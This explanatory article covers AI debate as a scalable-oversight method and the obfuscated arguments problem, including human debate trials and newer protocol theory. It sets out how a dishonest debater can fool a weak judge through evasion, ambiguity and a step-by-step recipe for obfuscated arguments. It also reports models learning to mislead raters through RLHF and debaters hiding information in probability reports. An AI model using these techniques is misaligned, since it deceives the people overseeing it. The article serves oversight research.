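# The obfuscated arguments problem and whether AI debate needs new theory or more human experiments

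## What AI debate is and what its rules are meant to guarantee

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge who knows less than they do, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The hope is that a person can reward the right answer even if they could not have produced it or followed all the reasoning behind it.

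### The trouble with rewarding approval

Developers already train language models on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. People can demonstrate some tasks to an AI system, such as labelling a photograph. Few people could demonstrate a backflip in a robot's unfamiliar body, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. Irving and colleagues point out that people can neither do nor assess some other tasks, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the flaw in the answer is too subtle to notice. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the proposal, gives the examples of an agent that works in computer security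 and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

When reviewers can't reliably check an AI system's work, rewarding it for their approval concentrates its mistakes where they are weakest, which is worse than adding noise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with AI systems that do research. Training selects for output that looks correct to reviewers, because the system loses reward for the mistakes they catch but not for those they miss.

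It is less clear how strong this effect is in ordinary training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge answers from a model before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of a reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they report that in the reading task the reward model never saw the story, and that the model being trained saw so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they fixed one version of the experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model stopped gaming the reward. They did not repeat the part with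 human raters, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. That incentive is enough to motivate debate, even if its current effect is small.

### The game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge may simply be told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. A debate's protocol is the set of rules for who speaks, what they may claim, what the judge checks, and how the reward depends on the verdict.

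The two debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues took this idea from Go. A novice cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, but can ask a second copy for the best reply, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. After training, the model can give its opening answer without running the debate. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a model that has learned to predict human verdicts can judge most of them.

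"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The debate has then narrowed the question from which holiday is best in the world to how fast a passport can be issued, which an ordinary judge can settle.

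The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as how the beaches compare or what Alaska's summers are like. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path down it. That path is informative only because each debater has a strong incentive to attack the opponent's weakest point. For the same reason, debaters are not allowed to change their answers. If Alice responded to the Bali suggestion by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, since Bali was good enough to beat her original answer. A single flaw also defeats an argument, even if the debater who made it has several other points that stand, which is not how people usually score a debate.

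The proposal rests on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as its central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep each new falsehood consistent with the facts and with earlier falsehoods, while the critic needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues tested the idea informally by having two people debate what a photograph showed, before a judge who could not see it. For example, the honest player says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye, and the liar, who is arguing for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that the top and bottom of the rectangle should then be green too. The argument narrows until it is about a single pixel, which the honest player is allowed to reveal. The honest player usually won.

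The one formal experiment in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits and no human participants. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. It won on only 74.4% when the other program didn't have to name its digit in advance, an early sign that the details of a protocol matter. The experiment is weak evidence about debates in words, though, because the programs could reveal only genuine pixels, while a debater using words can make false statements.

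If the bet holds, the game's Nash equilibria should reflect it. These are pairs of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, and that self-play would bring models close to one. They had no theorem showing that self-play would do this. They could imagine training going in circles, where both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

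### Why a weak judge might settle hard questions

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. The human judge is modeled as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Theorists usually use polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible". H can solve only problems that are feasible in this sense by itself, and the question is which harder problems it can judge correctly with the debaters' help.

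Alone, H can answer only the questions that are themselves solvable in polynomial time, a class called P. If one AI system may hand it a piece of evidence *x*, H can settle every question whose "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, however hard the proof is to find. That class is NP. Now let Bob reply to *x* with a statement *y* of his own. With perfect play Alice wins exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

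that is, when there is some statement *x* such that, whatever Bob answers, the judge accepts her side of question *q*. Every further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all" to the formula, and the class of questions grows with it.

If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, the set of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. By a textbook theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula, with a polynomial-time H at the end. Alice chooses the values for the "there is" statements and Bob chooses those for the "for all" statements. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win against every reply, so under perfect play the winner reveals the answer. The judge only has to run H once, on the finished transcript.

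Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes are among the numbers of up to 200 binary digits. There are about 10⁶⁰ such numbers, so the judge cannot count the primes. But Alice must also say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob picks that half. She then splits it, Bob picks again, and after about 200 rounds they are down to a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that one number for primality. Alice's only safe strategy is to give the true total at the start.

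To play his part, Bob has to know, at every split, which half contains the lie. This is easy if he can compute the true counts, but the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of *n* digits, or about 2¹⁰⁰ steps at 200 digits. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation. It also assumes that the judge, though weak, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues were open about both assumptions and called the complexity results "analogies only". The first assumption has turned out to be more troublesome in theory, because a debater with limited computation may know that an argument is false and still be unable to find the false step. Barnes described this failure in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

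### What the rules have to guarantee

Real judges are people, and nobody has a formula for human judgement, so later theorists treat it as a black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models it as an oracle that answers one small question per query, in a single step, and no proof may use anything about how the oracle works inside. The debaters may also query the oracle, but they do this by predicting what a person would say, based on what they learned in training. Only the judge's queries take human time. For an AI system that drafts contracts, the aim is to show a human rater a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract grows.

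The black box is also the reason there are two debaters. Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. This result does not hold in general when the computation can consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore efficient checking by having two provers compete.

A debate protocol should be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim cannot gain by doing so. Formally, these guarantees use two fixed probabilities, *c* above one half and *s* below it. If the claim is true, the honest Alice must get the judge to accept it with probability at least *c*, whatever strategy Bob uses. If the claim is false, the honest Bob must keep the probability of acceptance at or below *s*, whatever strategy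 Alice uses. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two probabilities.

A protocol needs completeness so that it doesn't reject good work, and soundness so that it doesn't reward lies. But even if the game has a pair of honest strategies that win, training still has to reach them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the answering model to be right on almost all questions of the kind it trains on.

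Most protocols for hard questions also rely on decomposition, which means splitting a claim into subclaims whose answers together settle it. A recursive debate picks one subclaim, splits that, and continues until a person can judge what is left. The 2025 paper gives an example from software. One debater, the author, submits a large change to a program, and the other, the critic, claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic objects that the live system runs a different version from the documented one. A person can check the version number in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

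To be worth the extra effort, debate should also work better than simpler methods. Experiments usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions, with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a consultant defending the wrong answer can hide relevant evidence from the judge. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up.

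Completeness and soundness are guarantees about who wins a debate, and they don't limit what else a judge learns from the transcript, even if the verdict is always correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note that a debater can often win in many different ways and may choose among them for reasons of its own. In the protocol they study, a debater reports a long series of probabilities and can shift each one slightly without losing. These shifts can carry information about an unrelated matter, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

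### Where the uncertainty now lies

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. The protocol must make honesty the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power, which means dealing with obfuscated arguments. The human answers that the debate ends on must be right often enough. The models must also have reached an equilibrium in training, without holding back strategies that would have earned them more reward. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make the whole argument.

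These requirements call for different kinds of research. The first needs a proof, and the second needs evidence about human judges. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that a judge might hold a false belief so firmly that no honest argument could change it, or might lose track of a debate even if every step was simple. They called the adequacy of human judges an empirical question, and in 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell asked social scientists to help answer it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most of the theory leaves out training. A model may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists, especially when it has to learn the judge's standards from the verdicts alone.

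The results also show that training can depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. They include cases in which a learner with a reliable judge can make at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts force any learner to make on the order of *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from *k* corrupted ones, the corruption adds close to *k* mistakes. These are worst cases and don't show that real debates behave this way, but they make it risky to assume that a judge who is nearly always right will produce a model that is nearly always right.

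Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that much of the work ahead was empirical and that further theory would be valuable too. Since then, theorists have proved new protocols and experimenters have tested debate with human and model judges. Researchers still disagree about whether progress now depends mainly on better rules or on better knowledge of how judges err and what debaters learn when they train against those judges.

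## The obfuscated arguments problem and the human debates that exposed it

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training AI systems that know more than their supervisors to hiring a physicist. A client who knows no physics and pays for answers that look good will get lazy and incorrect ones. If a set of rules let the client reliably get good answers, similar rules might work for training AI systems. If no such rules exist for human experts, training AI systems this way will probably be difficult too.

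### The trials

Two people who understood a physics question argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that test concepts more than calculation. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

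The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters could reliably get right, and that no single argument could settle. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so the team dropped its plan for statistical comparisons and set a stricter target of having judges pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Team members debated among themselves, looked for ways the dishonest side could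 win, changed the rules and tried again.

In August 2020, Barnes sought tougher opponents for the trained honest debaters, asking in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for volunteers who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception". Barnes and Christiano reported the results that December in *Debate update*. By then they were screening judges, who had to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. The aim was to find weaknesses rather than to measure how often debate works, and Barnes and Christiano give no win rates.

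### The tricks that new rules could answer

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked another one. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

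The team replaced free text with structured rounds. Each debater backs an answer with a few short claims and lists objections to the other side's claims. One disputed claim then becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In April 2021, Barnes explained to Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that a more careful judge would not have been enough. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't know the subject can't tell which mistake to look into. The debaters know, so they should choose where the debate goes next.

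This gave the dishonest debater a new way to stall. If chance decides which side chooses the next claim, the dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reaches a claim the judge can settle. Draws help the dishonest debater nearly as much as wins, because a method that keeps producing draws can't train anything. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. If neither is willing to, the debate ends, and if both are, one is picked at random. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake can give up points several times on the way down to it, because exposing it wins them all back. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points each time and never finds a mistake that would recover them.

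Dishonest debaters also made only true claims but arranged them to suggest a false conclusion, typically by breaking the problem down in the wrong way. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack, but every claim was correct. The team added a question to every round, which it called the meta-debate: given everything both sides have said here, which answer is better? The honest debater could then choose that question as the disputed point and argue that the claims didn't support the conclusion.

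Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with the air inside it, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but no water has to spill, because the air pocket no longer displaces any. The argument fails on both readings, but each round covered only one claim, so the debater could use whichever reading suited the claim under attack.

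The team's answer was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient later. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with an AI model. For human debaters, the team devised substitutes, such as a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question.

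Cross-examination also made debate stronger in theory. If the debaters have unlimited computation, it extends the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. At this point, the rules seemed to be improving in both theory and practice.

The last of these repairs concerned probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the truth the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points on the honest one for each of the 98 true claims, or 2 points in all, but loses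 about 5.3 for each of the two false ones, so the honest debater finishes more than 8 points ahead. This works only if training maximises the expected score rather than the chance of winning.

### The trick that no rule answered

Barnes had run into an early form of the remaining problem while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. If friction is ignored, the water has to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. But a second argument, based on Bernoulli's principle (pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid moves faster), seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that the second argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

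An honest debater in that position has nothing to attack. A judge might still prefer the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler, but then the judge is weighing two whole arguments against each other. Judges who don't know the subject are likely to do this badly, and debate was supposed to make it unnecessary by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither knows which steps are wrong. A few wrong steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that an unguided search will probably miss them. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

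The honest debater must also be unable to persuade the judge that any flaw would have turned up by now. Sometimes this is because a flaw would not have turned up. In other cases the honest debater has good reason to think it would have, but can't explain that reason, perhaps because it is an instinct built up over hundreds of similar problems.

An honest argument for a true conclusion can be just as long, and an error in any of its many steps would also be fatal. The dishonest debater can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere, though it is impossible to say where. In both cases, the judge hears one side present a complicated argument and say that the chance of an error is low enough to trust it, while the other side says that the chance is too high. If the judge checks a single step, it will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

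Changing the judge's default doesn't help. The rules at the start of 2020 treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw, which let obfuscated arguments win. If the judge instead disregarded every long argument until someone had verified it, the judge would also reject the long honest arguments that debate was invented to handle.

### The example of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge. Nobody has publicly identified the primes. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a smaller number from the same series. But Ivezic (2026) writes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-2048 is still out of reach for non-quantum computers. In late November,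 Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked it. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence that anyone had.

The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does. Fast tests can establish that a number is composite without finding its factors, and the honest debater runs one on RSA-2048. The result is "composite". To show that the test can be trusted, the honest debater gives a proof in two steps. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right about composite numbers.

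The dishonest debater argues in two steps that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, claiming first that it has none below some number X and then that it has none above X. They pick X so that both claims look equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one claim must be false, but doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell whether a factor lies above or below a given number could keep adjusting the number and factor RSA-2048 after about a thousand answers.

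So the honest debater can only reply, "One of your two claims is wrong, because my own argument is good." The dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the step that follows from it. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range of possible factors, and the honest debater keeps splitting the proof into smaller steps. Either way, the debate ends at a small statement that one side calls correct and the other calls probably correct. That statement is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is wrong only if the debate happens to have reached one of the two factors, which has practically no chance of happening.

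A judge with enough time to check every step could tell the two arguments apart. But Barnes and Christiano point out that the debate would then be unnecessary. Each side could write out its whole proof, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read through both.

They don't think this example would defeat debate. The proof behind the test is fairly short, and the honest debater could point out that finding a mistake in it should be far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake is then good evidence that there isn't one, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor shows very little. The judge might also ban arguments that depend on a problem everyone knows to be intractable. The example shows that the two sides can make the same complaint, but whether the problem matters depends on arguments without such an obvious sign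 of trouble.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for constructing an obfuscated argument without cryptography. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend, whether or not it is true. They choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should be one that an honest debater might make, and substantial enough that being allowed to assume it would help the debater's case if it is false. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats this process many times.

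The 50% matters because the two debaters may be copies of the same model. If the dishonest debater knew which subclaim was false, the honest one would probably know too and would attack it. The dishonest debater therefore has to choose subclaims whose truth neither of them knows.

Suppose the answer is false and the dishonest debater has chosen ten independent subclaims in this way. The chance that all ten are true is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The honest debater can therefore be 99.9% sure that the argument contains a false claim, but still sees only a 50% chance that any particular subclaim is false.

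Ten claims like this would not trouble a judge for long. About half of them are false, so checking any two would expose at least one false claim three times out of four. The real difficulty comes from applying the recipe again to each subclaim, which spreads the error more thinly. Barnes and Christiano show this with formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be any statement with a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater argues:

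1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it is the first, and if A is true, it is the second, because F is false. To defend the first, the debater chooses another coin-flip statement B and claims that B implies A, and that "B implies A" implies A. The debater defends the second in the same way with a new statement C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow at each split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

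Random checking does little better. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 for an even chance. Random checking works much better if the conclusion would survive a few mistakes, so that a false conclusion requires 100 wrong steps out of 1,000. Ten random checks then find at least one of them about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search or robust enough to fail only when it contained many errors. Some later protocols build on the second condition.

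The same thing can happen when debaters are good at estimating. Barnes and colleagues consider a counting game like the one in which Alice claims to know the number of primes in a range. Suppose both debaters know the true total for the whole range and can count small pieces exactly, but can only estimate the counts for pieces in between. Alice overstates the total by 8. She adds an equal share of the excess to her best estimate for each half, so neither half looks worse. Bob has to guess which half to challenge, and Alice spreads the remaining excess in the same way at every later split. If the range splits twenty times before the pieces are small enough to count, there are about a million pieces and at most 8 of them can be wrong. Bob's guesses will almost certainly lead to a piece that Alice has counted correctly.

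### The physics arguments

In RSA-2048 and the logic example, the argument has an obviously odd shape. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and that these did not look odd. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, as trees in which each claim branches into the subclaims that are supposed to establish it. Near the top of these trees, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they knew of no easy way to find it without reading every claim.

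For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest arguments, and these did not look much better. Each tree already had around 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. The two debaters barely disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches. In the largest disagreement, one side put the probability of a claim at about 100% and the other at 96%. A judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

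A dishonest debater can exploit such small differences to defeat a sound argument by expressing mild doubt about every claim in it. If an argument needs 30 independent claims to be true and each is 96% likely, the chance that they all hold is only about 29%. For the whole argument to be 90% likely, each claim has to be about 99.6% likely. The judge therefore has to decide whether each claim is 96% or 99.6% likely, and few people could tell the difference.

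Barnes and Christiano considered whether a judge could recognise obfuscated arguments by some other sign. One possible sign is that these arguments don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but honest debaters often have to depart from their own reasoning too. An expert takes shortcuts based on intuition, and has to justify each one to a layperson or argue the point without it. Length and complexity don't distinguish obfuscated arguments either, since honest arguments can be just as long and complex.

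In the discussion under the post, a reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the grounds for suspicion might be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may feel that a problem is simpler in terms of energy than in terms of forces. That feeling can be well founded even if the physicist's only argument for it is having solved many problems.

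### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano had always expected debaters to have limited computation. They had hoped that an AI system's clever internal ways of representing a problem would let it handle arguments far too long to write out. Debate would then let it show small parts of those arguments to a human to check. They came to think that this was too optimistic. If the honest debater's computation is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that computation.

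Debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only conclusions in a complexity class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie, and he sends Arthur a single written proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random numbers. A problem is in MA if every true claim has a proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least two thirds, and no false claim has a proof that he accepts with probability greater than one third. MA is roughly NP with randomized checking. Theorists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE, let alone NEXP.

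Another reader of the post made a practical suggestion that ran into the same limit. Each debater would first write out a complete argument in language the judge can follow, and the opponent could then quote contradictions or unsupported statements from it. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down, and that in theory it yields the complexity class MA. Debate could still help people with arguments too long for them to follow unaided, as long as those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training.

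The limit matters because people know many things that they can't write out as a proof. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but that experts can much less often produce, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert's concepts make the reasoning short, and the expert trusts those concepts partly because they have worked before. An AI system that has learned useful patterns from a huge amount of data would be in the same position. It could offer to show the judge how well a pattern had held up across its training data, but Barnes told Filan that a reasonably efficient model will not have kept those details, so it couldn't defend the claim piece by piece.

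Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be supported by arguments small or robust enough to check in this way. They thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it in each debate. Christiano had proposed a method for the second option, called learning the prior, and he and Barnes thought that theory or machine-learning experiments would probably test it better than more trials with people.

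Iterated amplification has the same problem without an opposing debater, so the opponent in debate is not the cause. Christiano proposed this method before debate. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and passing them to copies of a model that imitates human answers. A new model then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats with the new model. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The final answer may then be wrong, and the only sure way to tell a bad split from a good one may be to work through the whole tree of questions.

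### How much the trials added

Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out years earlier that perfect play could require more computing power than the debaters have. They say their only new observation is that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose in ordinary-language debates about ordinary physics questions, and that the result is hard to tell from honest play. If they are right, the difficulty extends beyond factoring and similar puzzles, and training that rewards winning could teach models to produce it.

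The evidence for that observation is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could become good at making them with practice. Barnes also said that some of the mechanics arguments might look a bit suspicious to someone who knew mechanics, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The trick's value was also less clear in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater has easier options such as evasion and ambiguity. It became clear once the new rules had blocked those options.

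The matter would be hard to settle just by running the same trials with more people. If skilled physicists looked for the flaws and usually found them, that would count against the claim as it applies to human debaters. But according to the reply to the reader's question, AI models might be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally very good at it.

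## The case that debate lacks the right protocols

AI models might be able to make obfuscated arguments that people rarely can, so more debates between people may not show how dangerous such arguments are. Some researchers therefore give priority to designing better debate protocols. Irving has worked on new protocols with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made such work central to its research agenda in May 2025, when Irving was the institute's chief scientist. A year later, he and several members of that team launched Resolution, a nonprofit that relies heavily on theory. Its founders argue that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that theory is therefore the better way to choose between lines of research.

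### A fault in the rules

Barnes's team dealt with earlier tricks by changing the rules of debate, which suggests to the theorists that obfuscation is also a fault in the rules. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras blame existing protocols for letting a dishonest debater, with little computation, force an honest one to solve an intractable problem. Testing the same protocol with more judges would give a better estimate of how often it fails but would not fix it.

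Iterated amplification has the same problem. In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that other methods in which models help supervise models are likely to have it too. One such method is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises answers against written principles. A fix for debate might therefore be useful for these other methods too.

The argument shows what kind of fix obfuscation requires, but not how often obfuscation will happen. UK AISI lists that as an open question in its agenda and asks for a dataset to test whether obfuscated arguments appear in debates between AI systems. Irving also acknowledges that experiments, not theory, first exposed the problem.

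### Debaters that don't exist yet

Experiments can only test debaters that exist, but a guarantee has to cover stronger ones. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers can study systems nobody has built in at least three ways: train models as close to them as possible, design small experiments that reproduce an expected obstacle, or write down a mathematical model. He thinks AI companies mainly do the first and do very little theory.

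In The Cognitive Revolution's March 2026 episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving doubted that current debate experiments come close to the original proposal. It imagined dozens of exchanges, but models from 2024 and early 2025 could manage only about two. An experiment by Khan and colleagues also troubled him. Models debated a story that the judge couldn't read, while a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. According to Irving, honesty still won with the program switched off, even though the judge then couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones and a skilled liar should have been able to avoid being caught. He concluded that the models were bad at inventing plausible lies, gave themselves away, or preferred to tell the truth. In any of these cases, the result is weak evidence about debaters that lie well.

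Irving also thinks the change could come suddenly. As a student he wrote a program to play a board game, and he kept beating it as he let it look more moves ahead. Then he added a couple more moves, and it beat him every time. When a surprise like this comes from a weak model, developers can recover by noticing the weakness and training again. Irving fears they may not get a second try if a supervision method fails on a very capable model.

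As Irving himself says, theory avoids the limits of current models only if the theorist has imagined future models correctly. A proof about a debater or judge unlike the real ones covers the wrong case, just as an experiment on weak models does.

Cryptographers don't certify an encryption scheme by counting failed attacks. They try to prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a problem they have good reason to think infeasible, so the proof covers attackers they haven't tested against. Theorists want a similar proof for debate, showing that no debater with a given amount of computation gains by lying. The comparison breaks down at the judge, because cryptographers can specify exactly what the honest parties compute, but nobody has a specification of the human judgement that a debate protocol relies on.

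### Problems for outsiders

The theorists also argue, on practical grounds, that they can give parts of the work to people who have never thought about AI safety. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for academics, compares AI security to information theory, which became far more tractable once it had the concept of entropy. UK AISI suspects that AI security has similar concepts that no one has yet formalised. The list contains ten problems about debate protocols, most of them about prover-estimator debate, in which one debater argues and the other assigns probabilities to the claims.

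The proof that a good enough estimator exists depends on an algorithm that takes exponential time, and one of the ten problems is to prove that this is unavoidable or find a counterexample. Another is whether a protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate lacks, without also bringing back obfuscated arguments. Theorems show that adding error correction can make an unreliable computation reliable, and a third problem is whether anything similar is possible for arguments in ordinary language.

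A complexity theorist can attempt most of these problems without a full picture of how debate would make an AI system safe. UK AISI thinks ten times as many theorists could work on alignment with just the problems already known. Its alignment team ran a £30 million fund, the Alignment Project, to bring in outside researchers.

The danger is that someone solves a well-posed problem that turns out to be the wrong one. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that the Alignment Research Center, a theory group Christiano founded, publishes its conjectures with a warning that a proof might only reveal that the group had meant to ask something slightly different. A reader of UK AISI's agenda doubted that systematic human error could be separated cleanly from the rest of the problem, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. The reply was that a weaker assumption about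 people might be enough, but would still be a big one.

### What the safety case would prove

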